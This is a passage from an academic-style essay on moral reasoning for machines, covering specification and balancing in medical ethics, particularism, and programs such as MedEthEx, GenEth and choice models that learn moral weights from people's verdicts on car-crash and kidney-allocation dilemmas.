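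The fourth version resembles one that Beauchamp and Childress give. Richardson doubted that it was a specification of respect for autonomy, and *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) explains how it could fail. If a patient changes her mind while still competent but never updates the document, a doctor who follows the document satisfies the fourth version without respecting her autonomy. The fifth version rules this out.

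If the woman never changed her mind, the doctors should not use the ventilator under the fifth version. Beneficence needs specifying too, perhaps as a duty to benefit patients by means they have not validly refused. The two norms then no longer conflict, so nobody has to assign numerical weights to autonomy and length of life.

But someone else could specify the same principles differently. Suppose the woman now enjoys music and visitors and shows no sign of wanting to die. Her son might say that beneficence means serving patients' present interests, and that old directives bind doctors only when they do not conflict with those interests. His version also adds relevant content to the original principles, and it requires the ventilator. Richardson's test for a good specification is coherence, meaning that it fits with the other norms we accept on reflection. This test helps when one version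 clashes with our other commitments, but both versions here fit with many of them. Robert Veatch, whose ranking of principles appeared earlier, observes that specification seems to imply a lexical ranking within a limited domain. The doctors' version ranks past wishes above present interests, and the added clauses contain no reason for this ranking.

One of Richardson's own examples has the same weakness. The parents of a severely malformed newborn ask doctors to stop giving it food and water. Richardson specifies the rule against killing so that it covers human beings who have attained self-consciousness, as well as those who have the potential for it and would not be better off dead. It does not generally cover anyone else. According to *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, he offers almost no argument for drawing the line there. It is also unclear when someone would be better off dead,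 and deciding that requires the weighing that specification was designed to avoid.

The paper answers the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing intuitive balancing, in which people simply feel that one value matters more, from deliberative balancing, in which they give reasons. Doctors who override the parents' refusal of blood can explain that the child will die without a treatment that carries little risk or burden. Their explanation shows that a smaller benefit or a heavier burden might have changed the answer. A rule such as "respect parents' refusals unless they amount to neglect" hides this, because the weighing was already done in deciding what counts as neglect. Like the fixed ceiling on bystander risk, such a rule must also draw a line somewhere on a continuous scale of risk.

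This seems right about openness, and it answers the charge that balancing hides people's reasons. It is less convincing against the charge that the results are arbitrary, because two doctors can list the same reasons fully and publicly and still weigh them differently. Openness helps them see where they disagree, but it does not settle who is right.

Another alternative to balancing is casuistry, which compares a hard case with clearer ones. Carson Strong used it for an infant with trisomy 18, a serious chromosomal disorder, whose oesophagus does not reach her stomach. She has a 10% chance of surviving her first year, and would be severely mentally disabled if she did. Her parents do not want surgery. Strong compares her with two other infants who have the same defect. One has Klinefelter's syndrome and can expect a fairly normal life, so doctors should operate. The other lacks most of its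 brain, so doctors may follow the parents' wishes and stop treatment. He judges that the infant with trisomy 18 is closer to the second case. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* objects that the comparison adds nothing, because Strong's actual reasons are the infant's poor chance of survival and limited awareness, which he could have weighed directly.

Balancing and specification also both need an account of what is good for people, which "care" did not supply in the brake-failure scene. Whether doctors weigh the infant's quality of life or write "better off dead" into a rule, they need some idea of what makes a life worth having. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter will answer that differently from someone who thinks that being alive is valuable in itself. Beauchamp and Childress want principles that people with different moral theories can share, so they have good reason to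 leave the question open. But people can then agree on beneficence and on the medical facts and still disagree about whether an operation would benefit the child.

Specification also has no obvious stopping point. Furlan compares the result to the US tax code, with its 70,000 pages of rules, each sensible enough by itself. When two specified rules conflict, someone has to write another to settle it, and doctors have to know which rule covers their patient. Richardson never claimed that specification could resolve every conflict. A hospital can stop once its rules cover the common cases, but the uncommon ones will still require judgement.

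### Particularism

Particularists think these difficulties come from a mistake about how moral reasons work. Brad Hooker describes particularism as the view that a property can count in favour of an act in one situation and count against an act, or not count at all, in another, with no deeper principle to explain the change.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, gives the example of borrowing a book from a friend and then discovering that the friend stole it from the library. Borrowing something is normally a reason to return it to the lender. Dancy argues that here you have no reason at all to return the book to your friend, rather than a reason that the library's claim outweighs. The same feature can also count for one act and against another. Giving someone pleasure usually makes an act better, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse. Dancy concludes that we cannot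 predict how a reason will work in a new case from how it worked in earlier ones, because other features of the new case may affect it. This view is known as holism about reasons.

If he is right, the weighted sum has a deeper problem than Kagan suggested. A programmer could still write down Kagan's exception for self-defence, but a particularist expects further exceptions that no general formula covers.

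Ross has a good reply to many such examples. *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* discusses Cheat, a card game in which players have to lie. Lying to your children in this game is not even slightly wrong, so lying does not always count against an act. But the duty not to lie isn't one of Ross's basic duties. He thinks lying is normally wrong because it harms someone and breaks an implicit promise to tell the truth. In Cheat, lying harms nobody and the players have cancelled the promise, so the basic duties don't apply, but the direction in which they count hasn't changed.

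One can reply similarly to Dancy's examples. Perhaps a borrower promises to return a book only to someone who has a right to it. As for the torturer, Ross counted pleasure as good only "with certain limitations". A particularist will answer that we add these qualifications only after seeing and judging the example. That is true, but the qualified principle may still be true, since people often discover what they meant by a rule when a case tests it. The disagreement is therefore about whether the qualifications ever end.

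In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that holism does not lead to particularism, because a principle can state exactly when a feature changes its effect. For example, "Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone else's suffering" is a general principle, even though it makes the value of pleasure depend on context. Cecchini, in *Problems for hard moral particularism*, also finds the argument from holism unconvincing and prefers a theory with several general principles.

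For cases in which nobody knows all the exceptions, McKeever and Ridge propose default principles. Under such a principle, roughly, a certain feature is a reason against an act unless something else in the situation explains why it is not. "Do not lie" still holds as a default even though players lie in the card game Cheat, because the rules of the game explain why lying there is harmless. McKeever and Ridge also argue that the exceptions must be manageable, because people sometimes know that nothing in a situation cancels a reason, and a finite mind could not know this if it had to check for endless kinds of exception.

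Furlan objects to similar principles, which apply only when conditions are normal or nothing else is significant. He argues that they are too vague to guide anyone, and that vagueness was the problem specification was meant to solve. This seems too harsh for people, because someone who knows that lies need an explanation knows where to start and who has the burden of proof, even if they cannot list every good explanation. The objection is more serious for a programmer, because a car cannot act on "unless something explains why not" until someone has programmed what it should look for.

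Hooker's main worry about particularists is that other people could not rely on them. Suppose a neighbour asks for help with her harvest this week and promises to help with yours next month. You can plan on her help if you know that she regards promises as binding except in emergencies, but you have much less reason to count on it if you know only that she will consider everything afresh next month. Hooker argues in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad* (2000) that a shared commitment to rules gives people this assurance, and that a society of particularists would lack it.

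Dancy replies that people can judge case by case and still be predictable. We often know what a sensible friend will do without knowing any rule the friend follows. This works well among people who know each other and broadly agree, but strangers, who most need promises, know less about what each other will do. They know even less about what a self-driving car will do, and its judgements will affect people who never chose to deal with it, such as pedestrians who need to know whether it will stop at a crossing. But a stated rule helps them only if it is simple enough to remember, and few pedestrians would learn a code as long as the one Furlan describes.

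### Whether anyone could write morality down

John McDowell's case against rules starts from the question of whether anyone could state what a good person understands, not from the claim that the same reason can favour an act in one case and count against it in another. He argues that however carefully someone draws up a moral code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes them as wrong. This need not be because they have changed their mind, he says, since no formula could have captured their understanding in the first place.

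The uncodifiability thesis generalises this claim, holding that no set of rules can fully spell out how moral properties depend on non-moral ones. Furlan uses the example of kindness. Taking soup to a sick neighbour can be kind, and so can telling a friend an unwelcome truth or refusing to lend money to a gambler. Descriptions of many such acts in purely physical and psychological terms might have nothing in common that would let someone unfamiliar with the idea of kindness pick out the next example, though people who understand kindness can do so easily.

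McDowell's supporters often appeal to Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. Many different rules would produce the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, so a pupil who continues with 10 has grasped more than those four numbers contain. If even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of how to go on, then depending on one is not a special defect of ethics. Onora O'Neill and Roger Crisp use the same point to defend moral principles. They argue that if no rule is fully determinate, then rules were never meant to replace judgement, and people who believe in moral principles can accept that ethics cannot be codified without giving up anything important.

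Furlan also argues that no finite principle can cover every combination of non-moral facts, because there are infinitely many combinations and adding one more fact can always change the moral verdict. But an infinite number of combinations doesn't by itself rule out a finite principle. The rule "divisible by two" correctly sorts infinitely many numbers, and a weighted sum of six scores gives a verdict for infinitely many combinations. For every finite rule to fail, the combinations would have to be irregular as well as infinite in number.

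Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that right acts must share some pattern. Children learn to use the word "right" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to acts that nobody has ever shown them, which they could not do unless they had picked up a pattern that right acts share. The pattern may be complicated, and perhaps nobody can state it, as with the pattern that makes something a game. But if there were no pattern at all, nothing would separate right acts from wrong ones.

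Furlan replies that there is a pattern but it has exceptions. Nearly all crows are black, but being black is not part of what makes a bird a crow, and the next one could be white. Similarly, lies are usually wrong, but nothing guarantees that the next lie will be. He also compares ethics with art. A critic can explain a painting's beauty by its harmony and proportion, and these reasons are real, even though no procedure based on them would produce another beautiful painting.

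The comparison with crows answers only part of the argument, because competent people usually agree about the exceptions as well. They see that lying in a game of Cheat is fine, and they could not have learned this from the statistic that most lies are wrong. They must have learned a pattern that covers the exceptions too. But Jackson, Pettit and Smith haven't shown that anyone could write this pattern down at a usable length. Someone may recognise a face in any light without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. If moral understanding is like that, the pattern exists but cannot be used as a rule.

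### A network that classified moral cases

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how people learn the difference between right and wrong without using moral rules. Such a network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until inputs produce the right outputs, and nobody has to give the network a principle. The philosopher Marcello Guarini took up the suggestion and trained networks to classify moral cases.

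The network Guarini described in 2013 was tiny, with 8 input units, 24 hidden units between the input and the output, one output unit, and another 24 units that served as a short-term memory. Each case described Jack or Jill killing the other or allowing the other to die, along with a motive or a consequence, such as revenge, self-defence or the suffering of many innocent people. He fed each description into the network one phrase at a time. During training, the target output was 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. He trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267.

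Some of the cases came from a debate about abortion. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's example, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to treat allowing someone to die as permissible when this frees a person from a burden that others have imposed, and killing someone for the same purpose as impermissible. The network applied this distinction without error to 66 new test cases, 33 of killing and 33 of allowing death.

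Guarini then examined what the network had learned. It classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although every training case had included a motive or consequence. When he replaced the verb in a case with a meaningless input, leaving only the information that Jill did something to Jack and gained freedom from an imposed burden, the network classified it as permissible. Killing therefore seemed to count against an act and escaping a burden in its favour, with killing carrying more weight when both were present.

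The hidden units gave a similar result. Each case produces a pattern of activity across the 24 units, which one can treat as a point in a 24-dimensional space. Permissible cases lay towards one end of the dimension on which the cases varied most, and impermissible cases lay towards the other. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, freedom from a burden and relief from extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end.

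Guarini's network classified one case of killing to escape a burden as impermissible, even though the case lay nearer to the permissible cases on his measure of distance. He suggests that both features kept their directions throughout the network but changed in strength between the hidden units and the output. He thinks this may help explain why people can find two cases alike yet judge them differently, as with Thomson's violinist and abortion. However, the result depends on the measure of distance, and he knew of no evidence about which measure, if any, matches human judgements of moral similarity.

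Guarini concluded that the network does not support Dancy's particularism. Nobody had given it any principles, but pro tanto standards implicit in its connections best described its behaviour. If killing to escape a burden had counted only as a whole, it would be hard to explain why each part reliably moved cases in its own direction.

His view is a compromise, though. He keeps the direction of a reason fixed but lets its strength vary with other features. Planning usually makes a killing worse, for example, but careful planning in a just war may make it less bad by keeping the violence under control. He also asks whether a standard is surveyable, meaning short enough to use in reasoning. If the conditions that switch a reason on and off are too many to list, people have no usable standard. If they can list those conditions but not everything that makes the reason stronger or weaker, they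 can still know which way it counts. This view is close to Ross's and leaves no room for fixed weights. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), an earlier paper by Guarini, had already raised doubts about whether Dancy's view could explain how one case can be more or less similar to another.

The network is weak evidence about morality itself, because Guarini chose both the features and the training verdicts. If killing counted against an act throughout the training cases, we would expect the network to learn a steady direction for it. A network with hidden units can also learn a feature that counts for an act in some cases and against it in others, as pleasure does in Dancy's example, if its training cases include such reversals. Dancy could therefore say that this network found regular contributions because its training cases about Jack and Jill were regular. But the result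 gives him little support either, since he suggested that networks would show how moral learning could do without principles, and this one learned something much like principles.

Later systems have worked with far more varied material. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model called Delphi on people's moral judgements. It rates helping a friend as good but helping a friend spread fake news as bad, the kind of sensitivity to context that particularists emphasise. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, describes a system that combines stated principles with learning. It advises on medical dilemmas, is based on beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy, and was trained on clinical cases. They report that these principles were difficult to turn into something a computer could measure.

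A network that learns from verdicts may pick up exceptions that no programmer thought to write down. But it does not automatically provide reasons that people can inspect, which were what made balancing attractive. Guarini needed a separate analysis to find out what his network's hidden units were doing, even though there were only 24. The makers of such a network also still have to make moral choices. Guarini's treated killing to escape a burden as wrong and allowing death as permissible because he had trained it that way. If he had taken the opposite side in the argument about abortion, the same design could have learned that view instead.

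## The view that weights should be learned from people's verdicts

Many people could say which of two crashes would be worse, but few could say whether liberty deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.2. Someone who needs weights for a machine can therefore collect verdicts on many cases and work out which weights would produce them. Economists and marketing researchers have long studied preferences this way, asking people to choose between options instead of asking how much each feature matters.

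This approach has an answer to Rawls, because a weight of 0.3 can be preferred to 0.2 if it fits people's verdicts better. It also allows for McDowell's point that people can recognise the right answer without being able to state a rule for it, since they can still supply answers. Nobody has to settle on a moral theory first. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) points out that philosophers have debated the true principles for centuries, and proposes that machines use people's combined opinions instead. It cites a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that the combination may be morally better than any one person's view, because individual mistakes cancel out. However, this works only for mistakes that differ from person to person, and not for a prejudice that most people share.

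Verdicts on hard cases also contain information that is difficult to get otherwise. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, observe that psychologists' experiments often identify principles that influence moral judgement without showing how people judge when those principles conflict. They used a large set of verdicts on accident dilemmas to build a model that predicts how people resolve such conflicts and is still simple enough to explain.

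### Learning a rule from ethicists' verdicts

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson agreed with Ross that there are several duties, but worried that his reliance on intuition would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. With Chris Armen, they built MedEthEx, a program that learns how to weigh duties from cases on which ethicists agree. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) applies it to one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

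The program uses three of Beauchamp and Childress's principles: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. An ethicist scores each action on each principle, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 on non-maleficence, +2 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The ethicist judges that accepting the refusal is right, and the program subtracts the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one, which gives −4, −4 and +3.

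Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four such cases.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Medication that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he is convinced he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
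| Simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

From these cases, the program learned a rule that Anderson and colleagues put into words: challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate non-maleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. The rule gives an answer in all 18 cases the scoring allows. It also fits Ross's view that not harming people is a weightier duty than helping them, although nobody had programmed that view in.

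The rule is not a weighted sum, and Anderson and colleagues argue that fixed weights could not have produced the same verdicts. The table supports their argument. If n, b and a are the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, the antibiotic case requires 3a > 4n + 4b, so n + b < 0.75a. The chemotherapy case requires 2n + 2b > 2a, so n + b > a. No positive weights meet both conditions.

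But this depends on the scores as much as on morality. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +7 on autonomy instead of +2, weights of 1.1, 0.8 and 1 would reproduce the learned rule in all 18 cases. A score of +7 means that a competent patient's considered refusal nearly always wins, which is what the ethicists believed. Someone has to build that belief into either the rule or the scale.

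The scoring also leaves a difficult judgement to people. In the surgery case, the patient has resigned himself to being an outcast, and his doctor thinks this is due to depression. If the doctor thought the patient was at peace with his appearance, the refusal would count as fully autonomous and the program would recommend accepting it. MedEthEx asks the user questions to help with such scores, but it cannot examine the patient.

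### GenEth

The Andersons' later program, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson 2014), does not need a list of duties at the start. An ethicist enters cases one at a time and names the morally relevant features of each. One example is whether a car's automated controls should take over from its driver. The first two cases show how the program builds a rule.

1. A driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The features are preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The ethicist judges that the car should leave the driver in control, and the difference in scores is 0, 0 and +2.
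2. The program creates the mirror image of this case, 0, 0 and −2, as an example of a wrong verdict.
3. It starts with a rule so permissive that it prefers every action to every other, and then tightens it until it excludes the mirror image. The result is "prefer an action if it is at most 1 point worse for autonomy".
4. In the second case, a driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist judges that the car should take control, and the difference is 0, +2 and −2. The existing rule gets this wrong.
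5. The program tightens the old condition and adds an alternative. It now prefers an action if it is at most 1 point worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy, or if it is at least 1 point better on lane-keeping.

If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or widen a scale. GenEth makes each such change explicit, but the ethicist has to know the verdict first, as with Kagan's self-defence case.

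After six driving cases, the program had a rule with five alternatives. It prefers one action to another if at least one of these holds:

- It is better at keeping the car in its lane.
- It is better at preventing a collision.
- It is better at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It is better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most 1 point worse at preventing harm.
- It is at most 1 point worse on each of lane-keeping, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

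This rule fits all six cases, including one in which a driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital and the car should not interfere, but it can fail badly on a new case. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the automated controls would steer back. Under the rule, taking control is preferable because it better keeps the car in its lane, but leaving the driver in control is also preferable because it better prevents harm. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything and expect more cases to refine the rule. An ethicist would correct this mistake by entering the case, but someone would have to think of it first.

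Anderson and Anderson tested their program's rules in four areas, including driving and reminding patients to take their medication, by giving five ethicists 28 questions. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and no question had a majority against it. However, 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. This is good evidence that ethicists share many verdicts on fairly easy cases. It is little evidence about accident dilemmas, and Anderson and Anderson think that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree.

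### Learning weights from pairwise comparisons

Researchers who want to include the public need a method that tolerates disagreement. They usually use pairwise comparisons, in which people judge which of two options is better or worse. A choice model then treats each answer as partly random and gives every option a score. The larger the gap between two options' scores, the more likely people are to choose the higher-scoring one.

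The best-known choice model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If V(A) and V(B) are the scores of two options, the probability that someone chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B)))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%.

Suppose, in the case of the car with failed brakes, that each person an option spares adds 1 to its score, that a child adds a further 0.4, and that crossing against the signal subtracts 0.3 per person. Staying on course spares the three passengers, one of them a boy, and scores 3 + 0.4 = 3.4. Swerving spares the three pedestrians, who are crossing against the signal, and scores 3 − 0.9 = 2.1. The difference is 1.3, so the probability that someone chooses to stay is 1 / (1 + e^−1.3), or about 79%.

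Learning reverses this calculation. The program guesses the weights, calculates how probable they make each recorded answer, and adjusts them until the whole set of answers is as probable as possible. If only 60% of people chose to stay, the difference between the two scores would have to be about 0.4, and the program would shrink the weights for children and for crossing against the signal to fit this and all the other answers.

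The method can find weights only for features that someone has recorded. Most such models compute scores as a weighted sum, so Kagan's objection to adding up moral factors applies to them too.

### From individual weights to a group's

Noothigattu and colleagues turned pairwise comparisons into a complete procedure for choosing between crashes:

1. Ask many people to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a separate set of weights for each person.
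3. Combine these into a single set that approximates everyone's preferences.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the combined model to work out how people would rank the available options, and apply a voting rule to the rankings.

The last step applies only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle what to do. The first step used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. The choice model is related to Bradley and Terry's and goes back to Louis Thurstone and Frederick Mosteller. It uses the normal distribution (the bell curve) for the random part of people's answers.

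Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in their model, although different rules can generally pick different winners from the same votes. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, will accept the option with the highest score in the combined model. This makes the procedure fast enough for a moving car. Because every option has one score, the procedure also avoids circles like the one that a threshold on bystander risk produced among the three paths. But the "vote" is then effectively a weighted sum with one set of weights for everybody, so a minority that feels strongly about some feature can affect the result only by shifting the combined weights.

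The comparisons also average only 14 per person, which is very few for learning someone's individual weights when the outcomes vary in age, sex, number, species and much else. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem with a hierarchical model, in which each person's weights are a random draw from a distribution for their group. If most Danes give extra weight to children, the model initially assumes that a new Danish respondent probably does too, and adjusts as that person answers. It also estimates which weights go together. Someone who values infants highly, for example, probably values pregnant women highly too, so an answer about one is evidence about the other.

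Kim and colleagues scored outcomes on 18 features, such as being female, elderly or a doctor, and put the difference between two outcomes' scores into Bradley and Terry's formula. From 10,000 people who had each judged 13 dilemmas, they drew samples of 4 to 128, trained their hierarchical model on each person's first eight answers and tested it on the other five. Its accuracy rose steadily as they added people. A version that learned each person's weights in isolation did not improve, because it did not use other people's answers. Two versions that gave everyone the same weights improved, but predicted less accurately than the hierarchical model. So people differ enough for individual weights to be worth learning, and are similar enough that other people's answers help predict their verdicts.

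When the model has only eight answers from someone with rare convictions, borrowing from the group will tend to pull its estimate of their views towards the average. This matters little for predicting most people's answers, but it matters a good deal if that person is supposed to have a say in what the car does.

The 1,727 American respondents took longer over dilemmas where the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to 50%. Kim and colleagues took this as a sign that the model captures how people resolve dilemmas. It could equally mean that people often struggle with dilemmas where the prediction is near 50%, a difficulty their answers don't record.

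### Kidney allocation

Researchers have also tried the approach on kidney exchange, where computers already help to make decisions. Patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the swaps that give the most patients a kidney. Several sets of swaps often tie. Freedman, Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used learned weights to break these ties. According to the summary by Noothigattu and colleagues, 289 online workers compared eight simplified types of patient, and the algorithm chose the tied set whose patients had the largest total weight. This is a lexical ordering in which the number of transplants comes first and the weighted sum second. The public's preferences can therefore never reduce the number of transplants, which makes the design much easier to defend than one in which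 they could.

Noothigattu and colleagues object that the learned weights describe how often people choose one patient over another, not how much good a transplant does. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that treating the young patient is nine times as valuable. This can change who gets a kidney. In an invented example, one set of swaps would treat patients with weights of 9 and 1, and another would treat two patients with weights of 4 each. The first set has the higher total, 10 to 8. But Bradley and Terry's scores are the natural logarithms of such weights, and if we add the scores instead, the second set wins by about 2.8 to 2.2. Both versions predict the same answers to every pairwise comparison, so we can't use the answers to decide which to add.

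A later paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), reused data from the same research group and allowed for differences between respondents with a method economists had developed for the car market.

Other work on kidney allocation has raised doubts about the answers people give. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) cites studies by Kyle Boerstler, Vijay Keswani and their colleagues in which people gave unstable answers to pairwise comparisons, or found the questions difficult and had little confidence in their choices. It also cites an experiment in which participants often chose "undecided" when that option was available.

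Flanigan and Si also reexamined 20 interviews by Keswani and colleagues, in each of which a participant talked through three choices between patients. One participant had to choose between someone who would live 10 more years and had a dependent, and someone who would live 20 more years and had none, and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard, and found at least one in 18 of the 20 interviews. Eight participants showed such signs in at least two of their three choices. The figure of 18 probably overstates how common indecision was, because the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common whenever people think aloud. But a choice model that receives only the final answers treats any indecision as random noise.

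### Priorities that concern the whole rule

Flanigan and Si argue that pairwise comparisons can fail even when people answer them carefully. They call a person's view about how a decision rule should behave a "priority". In their version of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit one of two groups, someone might want to save as many people as possible, save members of their own family, and avoid harming any protected group disproportionately. A person can apply the first two priorities to each case separately, but the third, which they call proportionality, depends on what the rule does in all the other cases. Whether it would be unfair to sacrifice an elderly man this time depends on how often the rule sacrifices elderly people, which a person can't tell from a single question.

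Their simplest example has two goods and two possible recipients, one of whom belongs to the respondent's family. Suppose the respondent gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. There are four possible rules.

| Who gets the first good | Who gets the second | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative | Stranger | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Stranger | Relative | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
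| Relative | Relative | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Stranger | Stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The respondent is now asked who should get the first good. Equality favours the relative if the stranger will get the second good, and the stranger if the relative will. The question does not specify who will get the second good, so the two considerations cancel out, leaving only the slight preference for family. The same happens with the second good. The respondent therefore leans towards the relative both times, and the program learns to give the relative everything. By the respondent's own values, that rule scores 0.10, although a score of 0.95 was available.

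Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out like this on every question, no method can recover its weight from pairwise comparisons alone, however many are collected. The learned model may fit the answers perfectly, so no one could detect the mistake from the data.

A priority that cancels out only partly can mislead in a different way. Suppose the respondent wants one recipient to get 55% of the goods and the other 45%. Leaving the first with nothing would then be slightly worse than leaving the second with nothing, so the respondent leans towards the first on each separate question. A standard program would conclude that the first recipient should get everything, even though the respondent wanted a nearly even split.

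These results depend on Flanigan and Si's assumption that a respondent considers every possible way of handling the other cases and gives none of them special treatment. Real people might instead remember whom they favoured in the last question and try to even things out, or assume that the rule is fair elsewhere and judge the case on its own merits. The examples therefore prove that comparisons can hide a priority, but not that they usually do. The worry is still serious for accident dilemmas, because someone could choose to save the younger person in every comparison and yet be appalled by a fleet of cars that always sacrificed the old.

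### Conflict behind a forced answer

The other problem arises even when people can judge each case by itself. Flanigan and Si imagine a trolley that will kill either the respondent's mother or 1,000 other people. The respondent may have strong reasons on both sides and no view about which should take priority. They call this state conflict and contrast it with indifference, as when a trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag and there is hardly a reason on either side.

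The model separates the two by totalling the reasons for each option before subtracting one total from the other. Suppose the totals are 0.45 and 0.40 in the case of the mother, and 0.06 and 0.01 in the case of the sandwich. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so the standard choice model predicts the same split of answers. But the combined total is 0.85 for the mother and only 0.07 for the sandwich. A person who must pick an option anyway may rely on something that has little to do with their considered weights.

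Flanigan and Si simulated the effects of indecision with artificial respondents who weighed five features. When undecided, the respondents flipped a coin, followed their top priority, or chose the candidate most like themselves. The program treated their answers as if they followed the standard model.

| How respondents chose when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By flipping a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
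| By their top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| By similarity to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses measure how much worse the program's choices were than the best available ones, as a share of the range between the best and worst options. On average, then, forcing people to answer made the decisions only slightly worse. The errors in the weights were larger, at 14% to 24% of the maximum possible, and in the worst cases the losses from the decisions were large too. These problems may be acceptable to someone who only wants a program that usually chooses well, but they matter much more to someone who wants to publish the weights as a statement of what people value, or whose program will make rare decisions about who dies.

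One remedy is to let people say that they cannot decide. In the simulations, these answers were informative because they show that the reasons on the two sides are nearly balanced or that both are weak. At a moderate level of indecision, the program needed about 25 questions to bring its error in the weights below 0.05 (the maximum is 2). After 100 questions, the error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced answers from respondents who fitted the standard model perfectly and 0.34 when the program discarded the undecided answers. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference added almost nothing, so a single "undecided" button would be enough.

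The artificial respondents reported their indecision honestly, apart from some random noise. As Flanigan and Si point out, real respondents might say they are undecided to avoid the effort of thinking. The program also chose its questions to be as informative as possible, so the gains may be smaller in an ordinary survey. A car's designers can learn from undecided answers, but if most people are torn between two paths, somebody still has to choose what the car will do. Whoever chooses can at least be open that the public did not settle the question.

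Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly about priorities that concern the whole rule, which reporting indecision does not reveal. A program would first ask a person to describe how the rule should and should not behave. It would then ask for reasons after each comparison and add any new priority that came up. It would turn these descriptions into formulas and use them to interpret the person's choices. If someone chose the younger victim, for example, the program would take into account that the same person also wanted the harm spread fairly across age groups. Flanigan and Si have not yet tested this on real people, and they accept that some priorities would need other kinds of questions because comparisons alone cannot reveal their weights.

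The proposal brings back some of the work that learning from verdicts was meant to avoid. "Spread the harm fairly" could mean that each age group should suffer in proportion to its numbers, or to the time it spends on the road, and a program has to use one formula or the other. Flanigan and Si suggest that the program could keep both as possibilities and ask a further question only when they would lead to different decisions.

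## Whether the principles people endorse predict their verdicts

Asking people to describe their priorities is useful only if the descriptions relate to their verdicts. If weights determine verdicts, someone who gives autonomy a large weight should side with it more often than someone who gives it a small one. Researchers can test this by measuring weights and verdicts in the same people and calculating the correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean that how often people side with a principle rises exactly in line with the weight they give it, and 0 would mean that the weights do not help predict the verdicts.

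### Weights for six medical principles

Page (2012), in *The four principles*, ran this test on 94 first-year psychology students in Australia. To the four principles of medical ethics she added confidentiality and truth-telling, which Beauchamp and Childress treat as parts of autonomy. She measured the weights with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method that Thomas Saaty developed for decisions with several criteria:

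1. The person compares every pair of principles, which makes 15 pairs for six principles. For each pair, they say which principle matters more and how strongly, from 1 (equally important) to 9.
2. The researcher enters the answers in a table. If someone prefers autonomy to beneficence with a strength of 7, the cell in autonomy's row and beneficence's column is 7, and the mirror cell is 1/7.
3. A program finds the six weights, adding up to 1, that best represent the whole table.

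One participant, Person A, gave these answers.

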